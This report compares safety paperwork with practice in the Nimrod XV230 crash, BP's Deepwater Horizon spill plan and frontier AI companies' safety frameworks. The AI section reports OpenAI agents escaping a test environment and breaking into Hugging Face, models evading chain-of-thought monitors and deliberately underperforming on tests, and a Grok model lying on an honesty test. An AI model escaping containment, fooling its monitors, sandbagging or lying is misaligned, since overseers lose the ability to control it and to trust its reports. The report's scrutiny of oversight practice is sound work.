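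The system card and the auditor's report would each read the same in both cases. Telling the cases apart would require comparing exam scores with a more direct measure, such as whether beginners with access to the model do better on a harmless laboratory task than beginners without it. That is slow and expensive, which is one reason a company might choose an exam instead. An auditor can also verify an exam score in an afternoon.

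A score of 85% on the exam in this example would have led to stronger safeguards, so the exam wasn't strictly ceremonial. But the decision about safeguards would have rested on a number with little connection to the danger. A poor test leaves the company and its readers roughly as unsure as before whether the model is dangerous, although the readers may not realize it.

It is hard to say how far real frameworks resemble this one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that little is known about whether safety frameworks work in practice. Better information about compliance would help only partly. If auditors confirmed that every company had kept every promise, we would know that policy–practice decoupling was rare, but we would still need separate evidence that the promised tests and safeguards reduce the risk.

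### Whether there is an audit society

Maltby mainly objects that Power never defines an audit. He wrote that what the practices "really" are matters less than how people use the idea. By that standard, she points out, a personal trainer's "training audit" of a client's muscles belongs in the same category as the audit of a bank, and so does a project in which Scottish schoolchildren audit their own snacks. Counting everything called an audit shows that the word became popular, but perhaps not much more.

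She also thinks he gets the history wrong. In his account, auditing begins with distrustful investors and later spreads into the public sector. But England's royal Exchequer had a powerful system of audit in the twelfth century, long before modern companies existed. Professional accountants also did not take over all the auditing when they reached local government. They competed with government-appointed auditors and auditors elected by local taxpayers, and about a third of the old municipal corporations still used one of these two alternatives when the corporations disappeared in 1974.

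The most damaging criticism of Power's thesis concerns its evidence. Christopher Hood and colleagues compared public sector management in eight countries and found no dramatic growth in the role of audit, which had if anything declined. They called the thesis "a textbook case of selection on the dependent variable". Researchers make this mistake when they study only cases that show the expected result, such as organizations where audits grew and did harm, and then generalize from them. Power had encouraged this in 2003 by urging researchers to concentrate on evidence of negative consequences.

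Maltby suspects that much of the enthusiasm for the thesis comes from academics, doctors and civil servants who dislike answering to the public. She calls it "a stifled chorus of fury at being made accountable". Her remark is unkind and doesn't show that they are wrong, but she is right that Power says little about the people a good audit would help. Employees and creditors might have lost less if an auditor had warned them that a company was failing. Even an audit that a company pays for can reveal something unwelcome, as when Ernst & Young disclosed in 1997 that workers at a Nike factory in Vietnam faced lethal dangers.

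These objections seriously weaken the claim that auditing has taken over society. They do less to weaken the narrower claim that a particular audit can drift from its purpose or distort the work it checks, which the charity's history supports. Anyone judging a safety framework needs only the narrower claim. Frontier AI companies also have no standardized external audits, so it would be odd to complain that they are audited too much. Power's work is more useful there as advice on what to avoid when designing such audits.

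### Power's reply

Power has accepted much of the criticism. In *Afterword Audit Society 2.0?* (2022), he asks whether digital technology has overtaken his thesis as the boundaries between accounting, security and surveillance blur. In *Twenty-five years of the audit society* (2024), he takes up critics' objections that the original work was too British, tended to select cases that suited it, and had no theory of how the effects of auditing persist and change. He offers his later model of the audit trail as an answer.

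An audit trail is the chain of records that lets someone trace a reported figure back to the events behind it. The trail for a hospital's average waiting time would run from the published figure through a monthly spreadsheet to the times a receptionist typed in. Earlier theories, including Meyer and Rowan's, explained why an organization adopts such reporting even when its value is doubtful. Power asked why the reporting persists and grows even though the people who do it constantly complain about it.

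He argues that producing the records changes the people who produce them. Staff who know that a figure leaves out most of what matters still have to assemble it every month. With repetition, they come to treat it as a fact about how the organization is doing, and they get into the habit of making things traceable. They refine the records and apply the method to areas no regulator asked about. The system can therefore expand without anyone at the top deciding that it should.

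The same process can also do good, and on this point Power is less pessimistic than in his earlier work. A value that nobody records is easily overlooked. He cites the accounting scholar Anthony Hopwood, who observed that the cost of patient care was only an idea among health economists until accounting made it a fact that hospitals could act on. Power now describes the choice as a trade-off between the risks and benefits of accounting for values, and says that auditing is "not inherently pathological".

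The model fills the gap in the theory by describing a way auditing can sustain itself. It does little to address the charge of selecting convenient cases, because it explains how this happens but not how often. Finding that out would require following a fair sample of organizations, including those where audit trails faded away or improved the work.

If the model holds for AI companies, record-keeping could either help or hinder safety work. Requiring staff to record a score for biological risk before each release puts that risk on the agenda, and a manager who wants to ignore it has to disregard a number that colleagues can see. But after a few years of recording the score, staff may come to think of biological risk as whatever the test measures. A tester who is uneasy about an AI system for some other reason may then have nowhere on the form to record the concern.

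## Safety documents that did not shape decisions before two disasters

After a serious accident, investigators can often compare what an organization wrote about safety with what its staff knew and did. Outsiders can rarely do this otherwise, because they see only the documents. Investigators made this comparison after a British military aircraft caught fire in 2006 and after an American oil spill in 2010. In both cases, officials had recently accepted a long, reassuring document that missed the danger.

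### An aircraft that everyone assumed was safe

On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230, a Royal Air Force reconnaissance plane, caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in mid-air. All 14 people on board died. Fuel had most probably overflowed during the refuelling and reached a very hot air pipe low in the fuselage, in a compartment the crew couldn't get to. The manufacturers had introduced the danger in three stages between about 1969 and 1989.

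The Military Aviation Authority's *Manual of Air System Safety Cases* notes that the aircraft was flying as designed, and that the crew had operated it and the ground staff had maintained it correctly. Somebody therefore had to work out where the fuel could go, not just check for broken parts.

British regulations had required safety cases for military aircraft since September 2002. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular environment. Britain's offshore oil industry had to adopt safety cases after an explosion destroyed the Piper Alpha platform in 1988 and killed 167 people. They were meant to make the people running a dangerous operation identify its risks themselves instead of just following rules.

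BAE Systems, the successor to the Nimrod's original manufacturer, wrote the first two phases of the plane's safety case. The Ministry of Defence team that managed the Nimrod wrote the third, and QinetiQ, a defence technology company, acted as independent adviser. The work lasted from April 2001 to March 2005 and cost more than £400,000, according to the later inquiry, as quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*.

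*The Nimrod Review* (2009), the report of that inquiry, which Charles Haddon-Cave led, found that the people involved had begun by believing the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. If that was so, the safety case was only needed to record what everyone already knew.

The resulting document contained basic errors about the aircraft. The Military Aviation Authority's manual includes these:

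| In the safety case | On the aircraft |
|---|---|
| A fire detection and suppression system protected the compartment | The compartment had neither |
| The hot pipe was in use only while the engines started | It was in use throughout the flight, for air conditioning |
| Insulation kept the surface of the hot pipes below the temperature of the air inside | The insulation had gaps, was missing in places and was in poor condition in others |
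| A fuel coupling would leak about once in a million flying hours | Couplings leaked 30 times in 1988, and about once a fortnight by 2006 |

The air and ground crews at RAF Kinloss, the Nimrod's home base, could presumably have corrected most of this in an afternoon. But they had no part in writing the safety case, and very few knew that it existed, as Haddon-Cave (2017) recalled in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, a speech to the nuclear industry. The full safety case was available only on one computer terminal at a BAE site.

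### Three organizations and one unread report

BAE handed over its work at meetings in 2004. The executive summary *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230* states that the company had left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified". BAE's representatives gave the impression that they had finished the job, and deliberately did not disclose how much was outstanding. H73, the risk of a catastrophic fire from the hot pipe, was one of the hazards they had left both open and unclassified.

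Any careful reader of BAE's reports would have noticed the gaps, but the ministry's team had put a relatively junior person in charge and did not read them carefully. QinetiQ sent someone to the critical meeting without an adequate briefing, and later signed off the work without having read any of the reports. The ministry's team then assessed the outstanding hazards itself and classed H73 as "Tolerable". By then a similar pipe had burst on another Nimrod, in November 2004, which Haddon-Cave thought should have been a "wake up call".

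Part of this was conscious decoupling, since BAE's managers knew about the gap between the document and the work. The ministry and QinetiQ did not know, but Vaughan's structural secrecy only partly explains their ignorance, because the information was in reports they were supposed to read. Haddon-Cave also blamed years of budget cuts and reorganization at the ministry, including a target to cut costs by 20% in five years. He thought these had distracted people from safety, and he rejected a coroner's remark that the ministry had a "cavalier approach" to it.

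In his judgment, a competent safety case would have identified the fire risk, and the crew would have lived. BAE replied that nobody would ever finally determine the cause of the accident, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *BAE Systems, QinetiQ Blamed in U.K. for Nimrod Crash*. BAE's reply has some merit, because most of the wreckage disappeared before investigators could study it. But the uncertainty hardly excuses the safety case, which wrongly said that the compartment had a fire suppression system. That was an error wherever the fuel came from.

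### What the review changed

Haddon-Cave made 84 recommendations. In *Nimrod Review*, a statement issued in December 2009, he welcomed the ministry's acceptance of 80 of them (Haddon-Cave, 2009). The recommendations included an independent authority for military airworthiness. He wanted to keep safety cases but have the armed forces and their regulator write them, with a major role for the people who fly and maintain the aircraft. Each aircraft would have one short document and one register of its risks. He also wanted to call the documents "Risk Cases", to remind people that their purpose was to manage risk and not to assume safety.

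He found the same faults in military safety cases generally. Consultants who might never have seen the aircraft wrote them at great length, partly to justify the bill, and gave trivial hazards as much attention as catastrophic ones. Auditors then checked the process and ignored the substance. A former railway inspector had already told the inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash that auditors "tended to chase paper trails" and seldom asked whether a safety case was any good.

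The reforms seem to have worked only partly. In its manual, written years later, the Military Aviation Authority complains that safety cases are "all too often" just a store of evidence with no argument connecting it. The manual also keeps the old name, "safety case", and still defines the term as an argument that a system "is safe", which is close to the wording Haddon-Cave had asked the ministry to drop.

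### Walruses in the Gulf of Mexico

On 20 April 2010 there was an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon, a rig drilling a well for BP in about 5,000 feet of water in the Gulf of Mexico. It followed a blowout, an uncontrolled escape of oil and gas from the well. Eleven workers died, and more than four million barrels of oil flowed into the sea.

In its *Guidelines for Preparing Regional and Subregional Oil Spill Response Plans* (2006), the Minerals Management Service told each company to demonstrate that it was ready for "an efficient, coordinated, and effective response". BP's 582-page *Regional Oil Spill Response Plan* (2009) described such a response. According to Landman's *BP's Government-Approved, Fake Spill Response Plan*, its scenarios had beaches staying pristine and fish, birds and marine mammals escaping harm, even in a spill about ten times worse than estimates of the real one at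 the time.

BP's oil spill response plan had nothing on how to cope with a deepwater blowout, according to *Did Anyone Actually Read BP's Oil Spill Response Plan?*, a press release from PEER, a group that represents public employees. Legal Planet's *BP Deep Water Horizon Oil Commission Takes on All Sides* (2010) quotes a finding by the staff of the presidential commission on the spill that, when the blowout happened, BP had no tested way to stop it except drilling a relief well, which is slow. The staff also found that the regulator had at most four or five employees in Houston trying to oversee BP's efforts, one of whom compared the experience to standing in a hurricane.

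The response to the BP oil spill involved more than 6,000 vessels and nearly 48,000 people on its most demanding day. But the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling concluded that responders were using the same blunt tools as in the Exxon Valdez spill in Alaska 21 years before, and that the tools had limited effect.

Journalists and campaigners soon found parts of the plan that could not have been written with the Gulf in mind. BP had listed walruses, sea otters, sea lions and seals as local wildlife, though none of them live near the Gulf. The plan also listed a professor who had died in 2005 as an expert and gave wrong telephone numbers for several other experts, according to an Associated Press analysis carried in The Christian Science Monitor, *BP's gulf oil spill response plan lists the walrus*. The professor's entry shows only that nobody had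 updated the list. The mention of walruses is better evidence of copying, because even an outdated plan written for the Gulf would have had no reason to include them.

The errors in BP's spill response plan probably came from an Alaskan template. *Contingency Planning*, a law article on the spill, reports that other companies' plans used much the same language and contained similar errors, which pointed to such a template. The Center for Progressive Reform counts four other companies with nearly identical plans. A shared contractor may partly explain the similarity. BP's plan carries the copyright of The Response Group, and Shell's *Gulf of Mexico Regional Oil Spill Response Plan* (2010) credits the same firm with its graphics.

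Outsiders who treat copied passages as a warning sign can learn more from some parts of a document than from others. Companies drilling in the same sea use similar equipment, so they can reasonably share instructions for laying a floating barrier. But a list of vulnerable local animals is useless unless someone has checked it against the wildlife in that area.

### How officials came to approve it

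The Minerals Management Service approved BP's plan and repeatedly approved the similar ones. Its procedure may have helped errors spread. Under a notice the agency issued (Minerals Management Service, 2002), a company that wanted to drill could refer to a regional plan the agency had already approved instead of writing one for the site. This saved everyone work, but errors missed in one careless review could apply to every well the company drilled in the region.

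PEER suspected that no regulator had seriously read the plan. A less damning possibility is that officials checked only whether each required section was present, in which case a page headed "sensitive biological resources" would pass no matter which animals it listed.

Officials could have rejected BP's plan, and the ministry's team could have rejected BAE's work on the Nimrod. Their approval made little difference because they did not examine the claims on which safety depended. It may even have done some harm, since a company could later cite it as evidence that its plan was sound.

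### Plans for things nobody knows how to do

The American sociologist Lee Clarke had described plans like BP's a decade earlier. In *Mission Improbable* (1999), he studied the plans that governments and companies make for disasters they have little or no experience with, such as plans to rebuild society after a nuclear war or evacuate large numbers of people after a reactor meltdown. He called these plans "fantasy documents". They have no real chance of working, but their authors present them as promises they can keep, and the public takes them as a sign that somebody is in control.

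One of Clarke's cases was the set of plans for cleaning up oil in Prince William Sound, Alaska, before the Exxon Valdez ran aground there in 1989. He found the accepted strategies unrealistic. If BP's plan for the Gulf of Mexico was in fact based on an Alaskan template, the industry had continued its habit of unrealistic planning there and had copied some Alaskan animals into the plan.

The term applies better to the Gulf plan than to the Nimrod safety case. A diligent author could have written a good safety case for the Nimrod by looking inside the aircraft or asking a mechanic. Similar diligence at BP could have removed the walruses and corrected the telephone numbers, but the plan's author still wouldn't have known how to stop a blowout a mile underwater. *Contingency Planning* likewise says that no one had the technology to contain the oil once the blowout preventer, the device meant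 to seal the well, had failed.

An honest plan would have disclosed this. Disclosure would not have prevented the blowout, which the commission traced to mistakes by BP and two of its contractors, but it might have changed earlier decisions. Officials could have asked companies to develop containment equipment before drilling at such depths, or examined the blowout preventers much more closely. Because the plan described an effective response, these questions looked settled.

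A plan for an unfamiliar disaster can be realistic if it gives people the information they need, such as whom to call and where the boats are, and is plain about which part of the problem remains unsolved. Few companies will volunteer that admission in a document they need a regulator to approve.

Scientific American's *Safety First* reported that after the spill, the commission recommended a version of the safety case used in the North Sea. Safety cases had failed badly on the Nimrod, but the recommendation was still reasonable, and Haddon-Cave calls them "invaluable" when people use them properly. The regulator's successor, the Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement (2012), issued new guidance on response plans, based partly on what had gone wrong in the spill.

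### Safety work that cannot find a problem

*Probative blindness and false assurance about safety* (Rae and Alexander, 2017) calls safety work "probatively blind" when it provides assurance that the facts do not warrant. The term applies to both cases. An easy way to recognize such work is to ask whether its result would have been different if the system had been dangerous.

Haddon-Cave complained that people preparing safety cases for old military aircraft often just dug through design documents from decades earlier. This search gives the same reassuring answer whether a pipe's insulation is intact or has fallen off, because the original drawings show it in place. A more thorough search of those documents would make the report longer and its readers more confident without telling them more about the aircraft's current condition.

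The findings of probatively blind safety work don't depend on the danger. This is a different fault from being ceremonial, which means that nobody's decision depends on the findings. The weak biology exam discussed earlier was nearly probatively blind. If it had flagged dangerous and safe models at the same rate, the staff would have learned nothing from a pass, even at a company that always acted on the result.

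Safety work done blindly can be worse than none if it persuades people to stop looking for hazards. The Military Aviation Authority thinks this may have happened with the Nimrod aircraft, where belief in a fire suppression system that did not exist could have discouraged people from thinking further about fire.

### How much two failures can show

We know about these documents because people died and governments then funded long inquiries. Such inquiries don't examine the response plan of a company that hasn't had a spill. Because of this selection problem, which Power's critics raised, the two cases show what ceremonial paperwork looks like but not how common it is.

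The two disasters are also poor evidence that bad paperwork predicts accidents. Four other companies had nearly the same plan as BP and had no disaster like Deepwater Horizon. Hindsight makes the warning signs look clearer than they were. Investigators knew after the crash that H73 mattered, but in 2005 it was one of many unresolved hazards, and most of the others never brought down an aircraft. To say how unusual the Nimrod safety case was, we would need to know how many hazards remained open in the safety cases of aircraft that flew safely until they retired.

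Rae and Alexander report probative blindness in daily practice as well as in accidents. Ben Hutchinson, a safety researcher who has worked with Rae, studied health and safety audits. Bateman, summarizing the research in the magazine *Safeguard*, writes that the audits were not effective at detecting the weak signals that warn of disaster, and served more as a source of comfort. This agrees with what Haddon-Cave found in military audits. These studies of ordinary safety work suggest that the problem extends beyond organizations that have had a catastrophe, but they don't show what share of safety documents are ceremonial.

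## Published commitments and release decisions at frontier AI companies

Investigators of the Nimrod crash and the Gulf of Mexico oil spill read internal papers and questioned the people involved. Outsiders who want to know whether a frontier AI company's promises affected its release decisions mostly have to compare published documents. Many of these comparisons come from the Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog that tracks AI companies' safety policies. It looks for broken promises, so its cases don't show how often companies keep them.

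### OpenAI's two frameworks and the missing tiers

OpenAI's compliance framework of May 2026 covers cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control over a model. OpenAI described three tiers of ability for each except manipulation. A model at Tier 2 for loss of control, for instance, can reliably evade detection, even by monitors that read its chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before answering).

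In September 2026 the Midas Project accused OpenAI of failing to publish the risk assessments it had promised. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, reported that OpenAI had assigned no tiers to any major model since May: a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, GPT-5.6 itself in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. The omission could break California law, which requires large developers to follow their own frameworks. OpenAI replied that it was "confident" it complied, and that the newer document explained how its practices under the older Preparedness Framework fit the law.

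OpenAI promised to use tiers only "where appropriate and practicable", and called most of its loss-of-control tiers exploratory. Its framework doesn't clearly commit it to publishing a tier in every system card. But OpenAI did promise to record the results of risk assessments in a model report, which it equates with the transparency report that California requires developers to publish. The absence of any public tier is therefore hard to reconcile with the framework, unless OpenAI judged that tiers were inappropriate or impracticable for all three models.

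For cyberattacks, the omission is mostly a missing label, because Tier 3 matches almost word for word the definition of a "Critical" model in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), and OpenAI publicly rated Astra as Critical. The gap is more serious for loss of control because the framework has no loss-of-control category. When OpenAI released Astra, it did report in its *Safety overview* (2026) that the model could deliberately underperform on tests without its monitors noticing, and could sometimes evade them when told to carry out sabotage. Readers would have known whether OpenAI thought this amounted to "reliably" evading detection if the company had published a tier.

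But assigning a tier might not have changed much. The compliance framework doesn't list different mitigations for each tier, although Forlini writes that OpenAI committed itself to them. OpenAI promises only "appropriate" measures and not to deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds what OpenAI itself judges acceptable. The framework also omits the Preparedness Framework's strongest promise, to halt development of a Critical model. The document that OpenAI must follow under California law is therefore weaker on the most dangerous models than the voluntary one. On the public evidence, OpenAI used the Preparedness Framework to assess these models, and the compliance framework only accompanied their release.

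### Anthropic's two frameworks

Anthropic had split its commitments in a similar way a few months earlier. Its Responsible Scaling Policy promised specific safeguards, or a pause, once a model reached certain abilities. The company endorsed SB 53, but just before the law took effect in January 2026, it published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to meet the law's requirements. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, an article on the Midas Project's findings, Gallagher calls the framework "significantly thinner". It defines tiers of risk but attaches no binding mitigations to them. Gallagher argues that an auditor would probably find that Anthropic had followed the framework, because Anthropic designed it to be easy to pass.

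There is a reasonable case for having two documents. A legal duty to comply discourages ambitious promises, so a company may be willing to make them only in a document that the law doesn't cover. But the company can withdraw a voluntary promise when keeping it becomes expensive.

If Gallagher's description is right, the compliance framework could accompany Anthropic's releases but couldn't oblige the company to change its release decisions, because the tier requires no response.

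### GPT-5.3-Codex and the wording OpenAI called ambiguous

In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the model was the first to reach the "High" level for cybersecurity, one step below Critical. The Midas Project accused OpenAI of skipping a safeguard that its Preparedness Framework required at this level, and OpenAI denied the accusation (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

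The argument is about a table in the framework that describes each risk in one column and lists its safeguards in the next. For a model at the High level in cybersecurity, the safeguards include, without conditions, protection against misalignment (a model acting against its developer's intentions) before large-scale use inside the company. In the risk column, however, OpenAI wrote that a model able to get around its controls could undermine its other defences "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction.

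OpenAI said that the safeguard was therefore necessary only for a model with both abilities, and that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked the second. It called the wording "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the intended meaning in the model's system card. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, responded, "it doesn’t look ambiguous to me". Gallagher reports that the writers Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler also found the language clear.

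OpenAI's reading has some basis, since the safeguards in the table are meant to address the risks beside them, and a model that can't act alone for long may not pose this one. But the framework also lists arguments OpenAI could use to show that it has dealt with the danger of a misaligned model, and one of them is that the model lacks autonomous capability. This suggests that OpenAI should have made that argument to meet the requirement, instead of treating the requirement as irrelevant.

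The evidence that the model lacked autonomy was also indirect. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relied on substitute tests and the judgment of its own experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee that recommends safeguards to the company's leaders. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

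The High rating had consequences, since OpenAI wrote in the system card that it was activating the associated safeguards. But the framework didn't constrain the release on the disputed safeguard. OpenAI explained what the rule meant in the same document where it reported on its compliance, so outsiders couldn't object until the model was out.

The Midas Project had treated OpenAI's Preparedness Framework as binding under California law. Three months later, OpenAI made its new compliance framework the official one, which doesn't contain the disputed requirement. OpenAI may not have been trying to escape the requirement, since it also needed a document for the European Union's code of practice. But a similar dispute about a later model would concern a promise that OpenAI now presents as going beyond what the law requires.

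### xAI's honesty threshold

In August 2025 xAI, the developer of the Grok models, published a framework that said it would not deploy a model that lied more than 50% of the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A numerical limit like this should leave less room for interpretation, but a week later xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which had lied 71.9% of the time on the test.

According to Gallagher, xAI said the limit didn't apply because it had designed the model for coding. Gallagher replies that loss of control is arguably a greater danger when a model acts on its own, as coding models often do. A coding tool may have fewer occasions to mislead people than a general chatbot, but xAI could have included an exemption for coding models in the framework it had published only a week before.

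This is about the most direct check outsiders have of whether a finding can change a release decision. The result was well over the limit, but the company still released the model, so the framework did not change the decision in this case.

xAI later released Grok 4.1 Thinking, which scored 49%, just under the limit. The limit may have worked as intended, by making xAI improve the model until it was honest enough to release. It's also possible that xAI improved the score without making the model much more honest elsewhere, or that the model happened to land there. We would need to know how xAI arrived at that version, and how the earlier ones scored, to tell which.

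### Google's updated Deep Think

Google's dispute was about whether an old safety evaluation still covered an updated product. On 12 February 2026, Google released a new version of Deep Think, a reasoning mode for its Gemini 3 model. Deep Think scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. In its framework, Google promises evaluations whenever an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance".

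The Midas Project asked whether Google had published any safety evaluations of Deep Think. A spokesperson replied that Deep Think was running on the older Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied. When the group asked again, Google said it had also run further safety evaluations and that these had confirmed the model was safe to launch. A week after releasing Deep Think, Google launched Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher suspects that Deep Think had been running on this new model. If so, people used the new model for seven days while Google cited the evaluation of its predecessor.

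That is a plausible inference, but Google's promise doesn't depend on it. A score that more than doubles is a material increase in performance, whether Google replaced the underlying model or just found a better way to run it. Skill at abstract puzzles doesn't show that a model is more dangerous, but it's a good reason to check. The commitment Gallagher quotes is to evaluate, not to publish the results. If Google's second answer is accurate, it may have kept its word, and the results may have influenced the people who approved the launch, but the public can't tell whether they did. The only model card readers had that week was the older one, which could accompany the release but not inform the decision to approve it.

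### Anthropic's promise to pause

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped the most demanding promise in its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy. Version 3.0 no longer commits the company to pausing development if it can't meet its own safety requirements. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told TIME that the company couldn't make unilateral commitments while its competitors were "blazing ahead".

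Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, gave a more revealing explanation. Gallagher quotes him as saying that staff under the old framework faced "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". Crossing certain thresholds would have forced Anthropic to slow down, at a ruinous commercial cost, while other companies kept building. Karnofsky doesn't believe Anthropic made unreasonable calls under this pressure.

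Karnofsky's account counts against the view that the policy was purely ceremonial, since nobody would have felt pressure over a threshold if crossing it had no consequences. But test results are supposed to determine what the company does, and here the required action seems to have influenced how people judged the results. It was burdensome enough to give them a reason to prefer one result. Karnofsky has an interest in thinking that Anthropic's judgments were sound, and he might find it hard to tell whether they were, because people can sincerely find the convenient answer more convincing when the evidence is unclear. OpenAI's judgment that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked autonomy was open to the same pressure, though that doesn't show that it was wrong.

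In July 2024 the critics Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht predicted something like this, arguing that such policies "can and will easily be discarded once they become inconvenient". They reasoned that the investors and computing companies that pay for enormous training runs won't tolerate commitments that reduce their returns.

Withdrawing a promise is more honest than keeping it published with no intention of honouring it. Still, commercial pressure led to changes in this document before its terms could require a pause. Companies have found it easier to keep promises that require smaller sacrifices, such as the extra safeguards that several added as a precaution in 2025.

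OpenAI's Preparedness Framework allows the company to lower its required safeguards if a competitor releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must judge that doing so won't meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change, and stay more protective than the competitor. This lets OpenAI respond to a rival without abandoning the framework, but it makes the level of protection depend partly on the least careful developer.

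### California's complaint against OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their test environment and broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November. No court has yet ruled on his allegations.

California Attorney General Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* is mainly about what OpenAI told the public. Bonta alleges that OpenAI misleadingly claimed to monitor its models robustly, to test them in research environments secure enough to contain them, and to run its experimental tests under strict control and constant oversight. According to the complaint, OpenAI deliberately left safeguards off the models it was experimenting with, broke its own internal policies, and "ignored or missed" signs in the preceding weeks that its agents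 had got out. OpenAI has said that it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it. The complaint also states that OpenAI admitted to Bonta's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing.

Bonta is suing OpenAI under California's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law. The title page of the complaint doesn't list SB 53, although plaintiffs can base unfair competition claims on breaches of other laws. Boone (2026) reported in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that Bonta wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones.

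OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told Boone that the lawsuit appeared to single out the company over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He said OpenAI had since published detailed technical and independent reports on the incident, strengthened its safeguards, and created a framework for identifying agents that depart from its instructions or goals. He also said OpenAI had engaged constructively with the attorney general's office. Bonta disputes this and accuses the company of answering his subpoenas mostly with public material and redacted messages.

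OpenAI had already acknowledged in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published in August 2026, that it had focused its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest and had not monitored every run in which a model used tools. This supports Bonta's claim that there was a gap. Whether OpenAI misled anyone depends on exactly what it had promised before the incident.

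"Ignored or missed" covers two different failures. If managers saw the warning signs and carried on, OpenAI was knowingly departing from what it had told the public. If the signs never reached anyone who understood them, the case looks more like Vaughan's structural secrecy. Bonta favours the first explanation and blames a culture that put growth ahead of safety, but internal messages would be much better evidence on this point than public statements. If his account is right in either version, OpenAI's assurances did not control the testing they accompanied.

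### What followed from Astra's "Critical" rating

The best evidence of a framework changing a company's behavior also comes from OpenAI. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it couldn't rule out that Astra, then in development, had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. A model at this level can, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. OpenAI had taken similar steps in June 2025, when it outlined stronger safeguards and more testing as its models approached the High level for biology.

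OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September, and the company released the model two days later. By then OpenAI had slowed some training and tightened many controls, but it had also been responding to the Hugging Face incident. Its statements make it possible to roughly separate the effects of the rating from those of the incident.

| What OpenAI did | What prompted it |
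|---|---|
| Temporarily stopped models in its research clusters from running code or using tools that could reach the internet | The July incident |
| Paused some training of its latest models for two weeks | The July incident |
| Held back a large training run until 28 August | Both |
| Monitored every use of Astra with tools | The possible Critical rating |
| Paused work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements | The possible Critical rating |
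| Limited access to Astra's most advanced cyber abilities | The Critical rating |

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives the same order of events. OpenAI first imposed strict controls because of the incident, and soon after strengthened them because of the rating. The two-week pause is poor evidence that the framework works, because a company with no framework might have done the same after such an incident.

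OpenAI's expanded monitoring is better evidence, because the framework appears to have caused it. The new monitoring system already covered tool use in training and evaluations by Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and any model at least as capable. After 7 August, OpenAI extended it to all of Astra's tool use. The change was specific to the model that might be Critical and followed directly from that assessment. Monitoring was also expensive, adding roughly 20%, by OpenAI's estimate, to the computing cost of running the monitored models. Still, OpenAI might have monitored such a capable model more closely even without the framework.

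OpenAI acknowledged that the release restrictions would also prevent some legitimate work on fixing security flaws, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported on the day of release that a limited set of organizations would get the rest of the model first, with paying customers following "in the coming days". OpenAI wrote that it had delayed parts of Astra's development and release, but it didn't give the original date, so we can't tell how long the delay was. Customers can see the access limits for themselves, but the public has to rely on OpenAI's word about the paused work and the internal monitoring.

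It is less clear whether the promise to halt development had any effect. OpenAI stopped the work on Astra that failed its new security requirements and continued the work that met them. The framework may have allowed this, because it requires a halt only until OpenAI has "specified" adequate safeguards, and the company listed new controls when it announced the possible rating. But a halt that ends once the company has written a specification could be very short. OpenAI's leaders also have the final say on whether the safeguards are good enough. In 2025 the company expected to update the framework before any model became Critical, but on 18 August 2026 it still described changes to the framework as future work.

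When OpenAI released Astra, it reported that the model's reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessor's, because Astra had more control over its chain of thought and was less likely to reveal misbehavior there. This finding doesn't seem to have delayed the launch. The Preparedness Framework sets no minimum for how easy a model must be to monitor. The closest provision, which OpenAI lists only as a "potential response", is that the case for a highly capable model's safeguards should hold up against any ability the model has to undermine them. OpenAI's explanation was that Astra had evaded its monitors mostly in tests that instructed it to do so, and that it broke security restrictions less often than GPT-5.6 Sol overall.

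Monitors that read the chain of thought were one of the main safeguards OpenAI extended because of the rating, so this weakness is directly relevant to how much the rating achieved. The system also includes detectors that inspect the model's internal activity, and OpenAI had trained Astra to respect restrictions. In a test that tempted models to attack the surrounding security systems instead of doing their task, GPT-5.6 Sol, run without its usual safeguards, tried to reach the forbidden targets 56% of the time, and Astra never did. Six days after the release, OpenAI amended the system card to clarify how this test related to Astra's training. It also cautioned that seeing no failures in its tests did not establish that the model would be reliable in other settings.

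## Unannounced changes and standard wording in safety documents

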